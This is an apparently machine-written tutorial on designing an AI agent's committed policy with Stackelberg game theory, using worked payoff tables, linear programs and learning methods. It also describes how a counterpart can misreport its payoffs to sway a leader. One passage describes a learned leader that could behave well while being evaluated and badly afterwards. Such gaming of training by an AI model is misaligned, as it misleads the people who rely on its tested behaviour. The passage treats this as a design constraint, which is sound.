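# Designing an AI agent's policy so that others' best responses lead to good outcomes

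## The design problem and the game theory it needs

An AI agent that deals with self-interested people, firms or other AI agents changes which actions are in their interest. For example, a purchasing agent that drops late suppliers gives them more reason to deliver on time than one that forgives every late delivery. The designer controls only the agent's conduct, not the suppliers or the market. The design problem is to choose that conduct so that the others, each doing what is best for itself, produce an outcome that is good for everyone.

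The design problem can be described in terms from game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices. A game has players, each player has a list of strategies, and each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a payoff as a number for how desirable an outcome is to a player, "for whatever reason". A payoff therefore need not be money, and it already includes any concern the player has for others. A mixed strategy picks among the options at random with set probabilities, and players then compare average payoffs. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone, though the outcome can still be bad for every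 player.

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more by defecting whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so defecting is always the only best response, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1.

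The stag hunt can go wrong in a different way. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which is worth 2 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability *q* expects an average of 2*q* from hunting the stag and 1 from hunting a hare, so the stag is the best response when *q* is above one half and the hare is the best response when *q* is below it.

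One player can solve the coordination problem in a stag hunt by visibly and irrevocably setting off after the stag, because the other hunter then wants to follow. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same commitment to cooperate gets the cooperator exploited, because the other player does better by defecting.

Language models often fail to cooperate in both games. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios structured like these small games. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. The 15 models tested chose the action that maximises the sum of payoffs 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the time in stag hunts. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the averages are less useful than the variation between models. In the prisoner's dilemma,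 the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so a designer who doesn't know which model their agent will face can't assume it will cooperate.

### The quality game

Turocy and von Stengel also describe a game that differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one payoff and is much more useful for thinking about design. A seller gives good or bad service, and a customer buys or doesn't. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

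| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller gives good service | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Seller gives bad service | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Turocy and von Stengel's example, the seller is an internet provider. Good service costs more to provide, and the provider bears part of that cost even if nobody signs up, so its payoff from offering good service with no customer is 0. The contract cannot specify the level of service in a way that a court could check.

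Suppose the seller and the customer choose at the same time. The seller does better with bad service whether the customer buys (3 instead of 2) or not (1 instead of 0). The customer can work this out, and stays away because that gives 1, while buying bad service gives 0. The result is (1, 1), the game's only equilibrium, although both would do better at (2, 2). Turocy and von Stengel point out that making good service more valuable to the customer doesn't change this, because the seller still has no reason to provide it.

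This game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the customer's payoff for staying away from a good seller, which is 1 instead of 3. With this payoff, no strategy is best for the customer whatever the seller does, and the customer wants to buy when the service is good. A designer who sets the seller's policy can therefore influence the customer's choice, provided the customer can rely on the seller to follow it.

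### Stating the problem

Call the designed agent the leader and the other player the counterpart. The leader's policy *p* is a full rule for what it does in each situation, chance moves included. Write *u*(*p*, *r*) for the counterpart's average payoff when it answers policy *p* with response *r*. The best-response set *BR*(*p*) contains every response that makes *u*(*p*, *r*) as large as possible. The designer also needs a welfare criterion *W*, a formula that ranks outcomes. The problem is then:

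choose *p* to maximise *W*(*p*, *r*), where *r* belongs to *BR*(*p*).

The designer picks *p* but never *r*. An outcome such as (good, buy) is available only if some policy makes buying a best response.

*BR*(*p*) can contain more than one response, and then the formula doesn't determine which one the counterpart chooses. The usual convention, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) adopts in its formal definition, is that the counterpart breaks ties in the leader's favour. A cautious designer would assume the opposite. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) considers both cases and calls the resulting payoffs the highest and lowest leader payoff. Tie-breaking matters because good policies often push the counterpart to the point of indifference. In an example from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), the leader's best policy leaves the counterpart exactly indifferent,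 and the leader averages 2.5 if the counterpart breaks the tie in the leader's favour and 0.5 if it doesn't.

Game theorists call this structure a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output before its rivals do. According to Conitzer, the model requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the other player sees the commitment before moving. An announcement does not meet the first condition, because a seller who merely promises good service would earn 3 instead of 2 by breaking the promise once the customer has bought, and the customer knows this. With a binding policy, the seller does better than (1, 1).

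Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made the power to bind oneself a distinct subject of study. According to Conitzer, Schelling also suspected that theorists stop studying commitment when they model it as just another move in a game. The formula above is open to that complaint because it assumes that *p* is binding and that the counterpart believes it is.

A leader can fix its policy first and still act second. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the leader can see the counterpart's move before making its own, it can adopt the policy "cooperate if the counterpart cooperated, otherwise defect". The counterpart then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

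### Whose payoffs count

We have not yet specified *W*. In von Stackelberg's model, and in most of the literature since, it is the leader's own payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. Conitzer gives the intuition. If the leader commits to its part of any equilibrium, the counterpart's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so the leader does no worse than in that equilibrium if ties are broken in its favor. The argument does not depend on *W* being the leader's payoff, so it works just as well when *W* is the sum of everyone's payoffs.

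Whether a selfish leader benefits others depends on the game. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007) models two firms routing traffic over a shared link and some private ones. The leader may gain by overloading the shared link, because the other firm responds by moving traffic off it. This lowers the leader's delay but raises the other firm's by more. By contrast, in *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026), a large developer who moves first eliminates the equilibrium in which too little gets built. It still builds less than would be best for society, because it doesn't collect all of the benefit that new housing brings to others.

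Whether a leader's commitment is good for everyone depends on who is counted, as von Stackelberg's own setting shows. Suppose two firms sell the same good, and its price starts at 4,000 above unit cost and falls by 1 with each unit sold. If the firms choose simultaneously, each sells about 1,333 units and earns 1.78 million. If one firm instead commits first to selling 2,000 units, its rival's best response is 1,000, and they earn 2 million and 1 million. The firms' joint profit falls from 3.56 million to 3 million, but buyers get more units at a lower price, and their gain rises from 3.56 million to 4.5 million.

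When *W* covers everyone, the designer still has to choose how to combine their payoffs. Cobben and colleagues define three common criteria: the sum of payoffs (utilitarian), the smaller of the two payoffs (Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls), and the product of each player's gain over its worst possible payoff (Nash social welfare). In their scenarios, the same outcome is best under all three criteria in every game except Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The choice of criterion is therefore mostly unimportant for their purpose, which is to score choices against the best of all four outcomes.

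It is important for a designer who controls one player. Take a single prisoner's dilemma in which the leader can't see the counterpart's move, so that its policy is just a probability *q* of cooperating. The counterpart defects whatever *q* is. The leader averages 1 − *q* and the counterpart 1 + 2*q*. Mutual cooperation, the outcome that all three criteria rank first, is out of reach, and they disagree about what to do instead:

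| Welfare criterion | Leader's best policy | Leader's average | Counterpart's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's own payoff | always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | always cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| Smaller payoff | always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Product of gains | cooperate a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A leader that maximises the sum of both sides' payoffs lets the counterpart take everything, because each point the leader gives up earns the counterpart two. Some designers would accept that outcome but many wouldn't, so designers have to decide for themselves whether the sum is the right objective.

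Benevolent leaders appear in older work. Conitzer mentions some of it in a footnote but sets the case aside. In that work, which goes back at least to Tim Roughgarden in 2004, a system's owner controls part of the activity in it and steers many selfish users towards a system-wide objective. In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) treat the benevolent leader as the general case. Their leader maximises any chosen welfare function while assuming that the counterpart maximises its own payoff. The selfish leader is a special case, which they call "greedy".

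Levi and colleagues also give a selfish reason for not being greedy. A greedy leader maximises its own payoff, so greed is by definition best for it against a counterpart that really does respond. But the counterpart may be another agent designed as a leader. In Chicken, a greedy leader drives straight because it expects the other driver to swerve, which would give it a payoff of 1. If both drivers are greedy leaders, they crash and get −100 each. In another small test game, two greedy agents got −30 each, while two agents that maximised the smaller of the two players' payoffs got 0 each. Greed was the worse choice in that game whatever the other agent maximised. These are toy games, and the researchers know of no single welfare function that works well in all of them.

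### How this differs from mechanism design

Mechanism design, a large body of economic theory, addresses a neighbouring problem. As Maskin describes it in *Mechanism Design* (2007), it starts from a social goal and examines whether some institution could attain it. The designer is typically an authority, such as a government or an auction operator. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the authority can't control what the participants know or do, so it sets a decision rule, which restricts the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties.

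In both incentive design and the design of a single agent's policy, someone chooses first and self-interested players respond. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026), which is partly motivated by interacting AI agents, formulates incentive design in two levels: the designer sets parameters that determine a game, the players reach an equilibrium of that game, and the designer scores the result. The incentive designer changes the payoffs for every player, while the designer of a single agent takes the payoffs as given and chooses how that one player will act.

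*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a middle case, in which an outsider can't change the rules or forbid anything but can credibly promise payments. In one example, two users each pick a fast or a slow machine, and both lose if they pick the same one. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both pick the fast machine, and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. The first user's best choice is then the fast machine whatever the other user does, and the second user's is the slow one. They pick different machines, so the outsider pays nothing. In general, to secure an outcome the outsider must pay the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone, so an outcome that is already an equilibrium costs nothing.

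All three approaches apply to the quality game. An authority could require an opt-out clause that lets customers leave when service is bad. In Turocy and von Stengel's version, this cuts the seller's payoff for cheating a buyer from 3 to 1 and makes (good, buy) an equilibrium, though (bad, don't buy) remains one. An outsider with money could secure (good, buy) for a payment of 1, which is what the seller would gain by cheating. The designer of the seller's own agent can choose only how the seller behaves. The approaches can also be combined. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), the leader is a player who commits to both a strategy and payments.

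An authority has stronger tools, and a competent one will often be the better option, but often none exists. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the examples of a network manager who can't simply change the communication protocols and a broker who can't change an auctioneer's rules. An AI agent that meets agents from other companies is usually in the same position.

In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues study a version of the design problem that requires no authority. One player chooses a target payoff for itself and another for the other player, then looks for a strategy to which the other's best response produces exactly those payoffs. Their solution is for repeated play, where a policy can react to the other player's earlier moves. This version replaces the welfare criterion in the formula above with a pair of target payoffs,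 so the designer must also know which pairs some policy can reach. For example, no policy can reach (2, 2) in the single-round prisoner's dilemma if it can't see the other player's move.

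## Computing the policy to commit to

The design problem is hard to optimise because the counterpart's response can change abruptly. If a seller slowly raises the share of orders it serves well, customers stay away until the share passes some point, and then they all want to buy. A search that improves the policy in small steps can stall before reaching such a change. Trying every policy on a fine grid doesn't work either. Conitzer's formula for the size of the grid gives about 4 trillion policies for a leader with ten actions and probabilities in steps of one per cent, and the best policy may still lie between the grid points.

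### One linear program per response

*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, 2006) gives a fast, exact method. The method fixes the counterpart's response, then finds the best policy among those that make that response a best response.

Suppose the leader plays action *a* with probability *p*(*a*). Write *w*(*a*, *r*) for the value the designer puts on the outcome when the leader plays *a* and the counterpart plays *r*, and *u*(*a*, *r*) for the counterpart's payoff there. For one fixed response *r*, the task is to

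maximise Σ *p*(*a*) *w*(*a*, *r*)

subject to Σ *p*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *r*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *r*′) for every other response *r*′,

where the sums run over the leader's actions, and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The first line is the average value of the outcome. The second requires that the counterpart can't do better than *r*.

This is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve it in time that grows polynomially with its size. The designer solves one program for each possible response, so a counterpart with 50 responses requires 50 small programs. Some have no solution because no policy makes the corresponding response a best one. Among the rest, the program with the highest value gives the policy to commit to.

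Conitzer and Sandholm used the leader's own payoff as *w*. For a benevolent leader, only the first line changes, for example to the sum of both players' payoffs. The constraints stay the same because the counterpart still maximises its own payoff. To maximise the smaller of the two average payoffs, the designer adds an unknown *z*, requires it to be no larger than either player's average payoff, and maximises *z*. The program remains linear. The product of gains isn't linear, but its logarithm is concave (it has no local peaks lower than the highest one), and standard solvers handle such functions well.

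A policy to commit to is easier to compute than an equilibrium. According to Conitzer, deciding whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given level is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes impractically long on some large games.

### The quality game under commitment

Let *g* be the probability that the seller in the quality game gives good service. A customer who buys gets 2*g* on average and one who stays away gets 1, so buying is a best response when *g* is at least one half. The customer has two possible responses, so we solve two programs, one for each response.

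| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies that make this a best response | *g* ≥ ½ | *g* ≤ ½ |
| Seller's average payoff | 3 − *g* | 1 − *g* |
| Sum of average payoffs | 3 + *g* | 2 − *g* |
| Best policy for the seller | *g* = ½, worth 2.5 | *g* = 0, worth 1 |
| Best policy for the sum | *g* = 1, worth 4 | *g* = 0, worth 2 |

A selfish seller gives good service half the time, for payoffs of (2.5, 1). A seller that maximises the sum of payoffs always gives good service (*g* = 1), for payoffs of (2, 2). Maximising the smaller payoff or the product of gains also leads to *g* = 1, so these criteria agree here, although they disagreed in the single prisoner's dilemma.

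Even selfish commitment raises the total, from 2 to 3.5, but the seller keeps all of the increase. The customer gets 1, the same as it would get by staying away. Compared with the selfish policy, the benevolent policy gives the seller half a unit less and the customer one unit more. The seller still earns twice what it would without commitment, so a company might well agree to the benevolent policy.

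The selfish policy depends on what the customer can see. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* distinguishes a counterpart that knows only how often the leader takes each action from one that sees the particular action before responding. In the second case, randomising doesn't help the leader. A customer who can test the service before paying buys only when it is good, so the seller averages 2*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 + *g*, and even a selfish seller does best by always giving good service.

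### Ties and margins

At *g* = ½ the customer is indifferent between buying and not buying, but the seller averages 2.5 if they buy and 0.5 if they don't. The usual convention, optimistic tie-breaking, assumes that ties go the way the designer wants, while the more cautious pessimistic tie-breaking assumes the opposite. The linear programs above are optimistic because they let the designer choose *r* whenever *r* is among the best responses.

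Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the selfish seller has no best policy. At *g* = 0.5 the customer is indifferent and doesn't buy, and for every *g* above 0.5, a value slightly closer to 0.5 earns more. This matters little in practice, since *g* = 0.501 earns 2.499 and makes buying the customer's only best response. Buying is therefore an inducible response, meaning that a small change of policy can make it the only best response.

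The margin is how much the counterpart would lose by switching from the intended response to its next best one. In the quality game it is 2*g* − 1, which is only 0.002 at *g* = 0.501. With so small a margin, a customer who slightly misjudges the seller's record or finds the website annoying will go elsewhere. To avoid this, the designer can add the desired margin *m* to the right-hand side of each constraint in the linear program. A margin of 0.2 requires *g* = 0.6 and lowers the selfish seller's payoff by 0.1.

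The margin needed depends on how well the designer knows the counterpart. If the designer's estimate of each average payoff could be wrong by up to *e*, the intended response may be worth *e* less than estimated and the alternative *e* more, so only a margin above 2*e* is safe. With errors of up to 0.2, the seller should give good service more than 70% of the time. The benevolent policy of always giving good service has a margin of 1 without the designer having to aim for one, but a benevolent policy won't always have a margin.

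Some responses are not inducible. Suppose customers in the quality game can pay by card or by bank transfer and are indifferent between them at every *g*, but a card payment costs the seller 1. Then no choice of *g* makes paying by transfer strictly better for the customer. The seller can get 2.5 if customers happen to use transfers, but can count on no more than about 1.5. Von Stengel and Zamir analyse a game in which such ties leave the leader's payoff anywhere from 5 to 9. They give linear programs for both the lowest and the highest payoff, and a designer should compute both. The two are equal in generic games, meaning games whose payoffs contain no exact coincidences of this kind.

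Ties are common in games that people build, though. Software agents often face options that their scoring rules score equally, and round-number payoffs produce ties that randomly drawn payoffs wouldn't.

### What commitment is worth

Von Stengel and Zamir illustrate the value of commitment with an inspection game. A vendor licenses software to a customer, who can comply with the licence or cheat. Inspecting costs the vendor 1, and a customer caught cheating pays a heavy penalty. The vendor's payoff comes first.

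| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Vendor inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

Without commitment, no pair of fixed actions is stable. If the customer complies, the vendor stops inspecting, so the customer starts cheating and the vendor inspects again. In the only equilibrium, the vendor inspects with probability 1/10, the customer cheats with probability 1/5, and the vendor's average payoff is −2. If the vendor can commit, it still inspects with probability 1/10, but the customer complies and the vendor's average payoff rises to −1/10.

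So the vendor behaves the same way in both cases, and the whole gain comes from the customer's response. In the equilibrium, some cheating has to remain, or the vendor would have no reason to inspect, whereas a committed vendor inspects even if the customer never cheats.

The customer is again indifferent when the vendor inspects with probability exactly 1/10, and if the customer then cheats, the vendor averages −9.6. Inspecting 12% of the time instead gives the customer a margin of 2 in favor of complying and lowers the vendor's payoff by only 0.02. Each unit of margin therefore lowers the vendor's payoff by a hundredth of a unit, compared with half a unit for the selfish seller in the quality game. Designers can calculate this tradeoff before choosing a margin.

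The inspection game also shows a problem with using the sum of payoffs as a criterion. A vendor that maximises the sum never inspects, because unpunished cheating moves 10 from the vendor to the customer and leaves the total at 0, while deterring it lowers the total by 0.1. A designer who finds this absurd could maximise the smaller payoff instead, but the vendor would then inspect a tenth of the time again, which is a benevolent policy with no margin.

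Security agencies have used this kind of calculation to schedule inspections and patrols. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) reports that the ARMOR system began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, and that the US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related system in 2009. These systems show that the method scales to real schedules, but they provide little evidence about benevolent leaders, because the leader in them wants to deter an attacker whose payoff no one wants to raise.

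Committing to a single action can hurt a player. For example, a player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every time. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem shows that committing to a mixed policy cannot hurt in generic two-player games. With ties, the leader's payoff may lie anywhere in an interval, but that interval still compares favourably with the interval of equilibrium payoffs.

Conitzer explains why commitment also does at least as well for the leader as any correlated equilibrium, a category that includes every Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player ever gains by disobeying. Finding the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader is a linear program with two sets of constraints, one to keep each player obedient. A leader who commits is bound anyway, so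 its set can be removed, and removing constraints from a maximisation can never lower the maximum. The leader doesn't need the mediator either. The solution is an average over the recommendations that the counterpart might receive, so some single recommendation does at least as well as the average.

For a leader that maximises the sum of payoffs, the argument shows that the total is protected but not the leader's own payoff, as in the single prisoner's dilemma. An owner who won't accept that can add another linear constraint that sets a minimum for the leader's average payoff. These results are for two players, and most fail with three or more.

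Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measure how large the gain from commitment can be by dividing the leader's payoff with commitment by its payoff without it. In the quality game, a selfish seller gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to good service and 2.5 by committing to the half-and-half policy, so the ratio is 2 for a fixed action and 2.5 for a mixed policy.

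There is no upper limit, even in games with two actions each. Letchford proves it with this game, in which *ε* is a small positive number and the leader chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | *ε*, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1 − *ε*, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the counterpart does, so without commitment the counterpart plays Left and the leader gets *ε*. If the leader commits to Down, the counterpart plays Right and the leader gets 1 − *ε*, which is 99 times as much when *ε* = 0.01. The counterpart gets 1 either way, so the total less than doubles. In other games, commitment can increase the total by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, in a version of the quality game where a customer who stays away and a bad seller without customers each get 0.01 instead of 1, both sides get 0.01 without commitment and 2 when the seller commits to good service.

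In some classes of games, the leader's gain from commitment is bounded. Letchford considers *n* players who each route one unit of traffic through a network, where the cost of a link rises in proportion to the number of users. No commitment can bring the leader's cost below that of its lowest-cost route when the network is empty. In the worst case, all the other players take that route too and multiply its cost by *n*. Commitment can therefore cut the leader's cost by a factor of *n* at most, and Letchford constructs networks that come arbitrarily close to this bound.

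The two-player network in that proof also shows that the leader can gain by making the other player worse off. The leader takes a small detour over a link that the other player wants to use, which raises the link's cost enough that the other player switches to another route. The cost of that route hasn't changed, and the other player had rejected it before, so the switch leaves them worse off. A large value of commitment is therefore not evidence that commitment is good for everyone.

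### Counterparts with unknown payoffs

The linear programs require the counterpart's payoffs, which a designer rarely knows exactly. The Bayesian version of the problem assumes several kinds of counterpart, with known probabilities. The designer chooses the single policy that gives the best average result when each kind responds in its own interest.

Suppose some customers in the quality game have a better alternative, worth 1.6 instead of 1. They buy only if the seller gives good service at least 80% of the time. A selfish seller can serve everyone at *g* = 0.8 and earn 2.2, or stay at *g* = 0.5 and lose the demanding customers. If a share *s* of customers is demanding, the second policy earns 2.5 − 2*s*, which is more than 2.2 when *s* is below 15%. The benevolent seller sets *g* = 1, where both kinds buy, so the designer doesn't need to know the share of each.

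This example has one number to choose and two thresholds. In general, the designer has to consider every combination of responses. With ten kinds of counterpart and five responses each, there are nearly 10 million combinations, and each needs its own linear program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, so there is very probably no method that is fast in every case.

Approximation helps only a little. Letchford shows that a fast algorithm can guarantee a payoff of at least the best possible payoff divided by the number of kinds (a tenth of the best with ten kinds), and that no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. When all payoffs are non-negative, one simple way to get this guarantee is to solve the problem for each kind separately, weight each result by how common the kind is, and keep the policy with the highest weighted result. If the designer doesn't know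 how likely each kind is and wants the best result against the worst possible kind, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff.

The hardness results describe the worst cases. A game with three kinds of customer and four responses each requires solving 64 small programs, which a laptop can do immediately, and researchers have developed integer programs that handle larger games. The hardness results are therefore mainly a reason to keep the number of kinds small.

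Another option is to learn the payoffs from what the counterpart does. If a seller doesn't know the value of *g* at which a customer starts to buy, it can try 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on whether the customer buys, and keep halving the range. After seven trials, it knows the threshold to within 0.01.

A customer who knows that the seller is doing this has a reason to act picky. One who refuses every offer below *g* = 0.95 looks like someone with an alternative worth 1.9. A selfish seller will then settle on 0.95, and the customer gets 1.9 instead of 1. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) studies such deception in games where players move in turn. The counterpart reports a payoff function, and the leader believes the report and computes the best commitment against it. In one of the paper's examples, the counterpart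 gets 3 by being honest and 4 by lying.

Chen and colleagues also show that if the leader commits to fixed actions, the counterpart can lie to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart can also find its best lie quickly. They say that some online shoppers already do something like this, for instance by changing credit cards to escape personalised prices.

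In the quality game, the lie doesn't reduce the total payoff, since it pushes a selfish seller towards the benevolent policy. It is useless against a seller who already gives good service every time. But a leader that maximises the sum of payoffs can be misled by a counterpart that multiplies all of its reported payoffs by ten. The counterpart's best responses stay the same, so a selfish leader does nothing differently, but a leader that maximises the sum now gives the counterpart's interests ten times as much weight. Suppose the leader can do a favour that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 0.5. It should decline, but it will agree if the counterpart reports a benefit of 5. A benevolent leader therefore needs independent evidence about how much is at stake for the counterpart, as well as about which option it prefers.

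### Adding promised payments

A leader that can also promise money can induce more outcomes. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* gives methods for finding the best combination of policy and payments. For a fixed action *a*, the payment needed to induce response *r* is the counterpart's best payoff against *a* minus its payoff from *r*. For mixed policies, each linear program has one more unknown, the average payment for *r*, which is added to the counterpart's payoff from *r* in the constraints and subtracted from the leader's payoff in the objective.

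The same paper gives a game in which the leader needs both tools.

| | Left | Right | Middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Top | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |

In the only equilibrium, the leader plays Bottom, the counterpart plays Middle, and the payoffs are (0, 2). To get the counterpart to play Left instead, the leader commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promises to pay the counterpart 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the counterpart's actions then has an expected payoff of 2/3, and if it chooses Left, the leader's expected payoff is 1/3. The leader needs the payment because Right would otherwise be at least as good for the counterpart as Left. It also needs the mixed policy, because without it the payment required to make Left worth choosing over Middle would be too large.

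The leader gains 1/3 and the counterpart loses 4/3, so the total falls from 2 to 1. A leader that maximised the sum would stay at the equilibrium, because no outcome in this game has a total above 2.

If the leader wants to maximize the sum of payoffs, payments don't affect its objective, because what one side pays the other receives. The leader can therefore reach the highest total in the whole table by paying the counterpart enough to offset any gain from choosing a different action. In the single prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates and pays the counterpart 1 for cooperating too. The payoffs are (1, 3), for a total of 4, compared with a best total of 3 without payments. The leader ends up no worse off than under mutual defection. A selfish leader would defect and still pay the counterpart 1 to cooperate, for payoffs of (2, 1).

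Payments also make non-inducible responses inducible. The seller whose customers don't care how they pay can break the tie by offering a discount of 0.01 for bank transfers. Paying slightly more than necessary also creates a margin. But even with promised payments, computing the best policy to commit to stays NP-hard when the counterpart has private information about what it wants, and paying for cooperation gives counterparts a new reason to exaggerate how tempting the alternative is.

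### Games too large to write down

Linear programs need a list of actions and responses. A shopping platform that reacts to prices every hour has far too many policies to list, because each policy specifies an action for every possible history. Letchford finds fast algorithms for four special cases of games played over several moves, and shows that relaxing the assumptions behind those cases usually makes the problem NP-hard.

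Designers of agents for such games usually use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Applied naively to a leader, this method fails predictably. Suppose a seller's agent gives good service 70% of the time and customers are buying. Each bad delivery earns 3 and each good one earns 2, so an agent that learns from sales alone keeps lowering its quality until customers leave.

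In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is general. An update based only on actual play can, on average, move the leader's policy in a direction that lowers its payoff. They address this by including the counterpart's adaptation in the leader's training. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters.

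Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, a simulated counterpart adapts to the leader's policy by repeatedly checking what the leader would do in various situations, and the leader earns no reward. In the reward phase, the counterpart's behaviour stays fixed while the leader plays a new game against it and collects its reward. The learning algorithm credits that reward to the leader's actions in both phases, so the seller's agent can learn that good service brought the customers in.

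The leader must follow the same policy in both phases. If it could tell them apart, it could give good service while the customers adapt and bad service afterwards. So the policy may depend on what has happened in the game but not on anything that reveals the phase. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the best policy in the training problem is also the best policy to commit to. Gerstgrasser and Parkes had shown in *Oracles & Followers* (2022) that leader training can fail if counterparts jump straight to their best response, with no adaptation for the leader to observe.

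The theorem applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. It also replaces the best-response set with whatever the simulated counterpart ends up doing, so it gives no guarantee about real counterparts that adapt differently.

The experiments include two leaders that don't maximise their own profit. The first allocates one item to one of two buyers, aiming to maximise its value to whoever receives it. One buyer values it at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and the other values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Always giving it to the buyer who values it most would yield 0.44 on average, while the best rule that only makes offers to the buyers in turn yields 0.38. The trained leader first lets each buyer send one of two messages, which it can use to set the order and prices of its offers. Although the buyers choose their messages in their own interest, the leader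 reached 0.44 in all 25 training runs. With six possible values per buyer, no run reached the ideal of 0.694, but the best policies from each run averaged 0.684, compared with 0.65 for the best rule without messages.

The second leader is a shopping platform that decides which of two sellers to show, depending on their prices. The sellers set prices with a learning algorithm that can drift into tacit collusion, and the platform doesn't know their costs. Its criterion is consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain from their purchases after paying for them, not counting the sellers' profits. The trained platforms averaged 0.697, against 0.643 for the best fixed price cap. But five of the 25 runs scored below the cap, and a simple hand-made rule scored 0.736. That rule mostly shows only the cheaper seller, but shows both when both prices are low enough. A designer using this method should train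 many times, test each policy on new counterparts, and compare the best policy with the best simple rule they can think of.

The best learned policies scored 0.755. The one the researchers examined in detail differs from the hand-made rule only for some pairs of unequal prices. The sellers try such prices while learning but don't charge them in the long run. When costs were low, the learned policy led the sellers to the lower price in all 25 tests, and the hand-made rule did so in 20. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether this advantage would hold with sellers that learn in another way.

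## Making the policy binding and believed

The calculations so far assume that the leader will follow its policy and that the counterpart knows this. Even a benevolent agent can need this guarantee, because wanting a good outcome at every step can lead to a worse one. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in 1975 and called it the Samaritan's dilemma.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

A recipient decides whether to work. An agent sees the decision and then chooses whether to help. The agent's payoff comes first.

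| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent helps | 5, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Agent doesn't help | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs at each move always helps, because helping raises the total from 3 to 8 if the recipient worked and from 3 to 7 if it didn't. The recipient foresees this and doesn't work, because it gets 4 for not working and only 3 for working. The total is then 7. If the agent helped only after the recipient worked, the recipient would get 3 for working and 2 for not working, so it would work and the total would be 8.

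Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's own table, which only ranked the outcomes from 1 to 4. In that table, a recipient who gets no help prefers to work, but the dilemma is the same.

A different welfare criterion wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that maximises its own payoff, or the smaller of the two payoffs, also helps in both cases. The agent's mistake is applying the criterion one move at a time. Once the recipient has stayed idle, refusing to help only destroys value, and the refusal is useful only if the recipient expects it beforehand.

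A fixed promise doesn't work either. The recipient does better by staying idle whether the agent always helps (4 against 3) or never helps (2 against 1). The agent needs a conditional policy, which specifies how it will respond to each choice the recipient could make.

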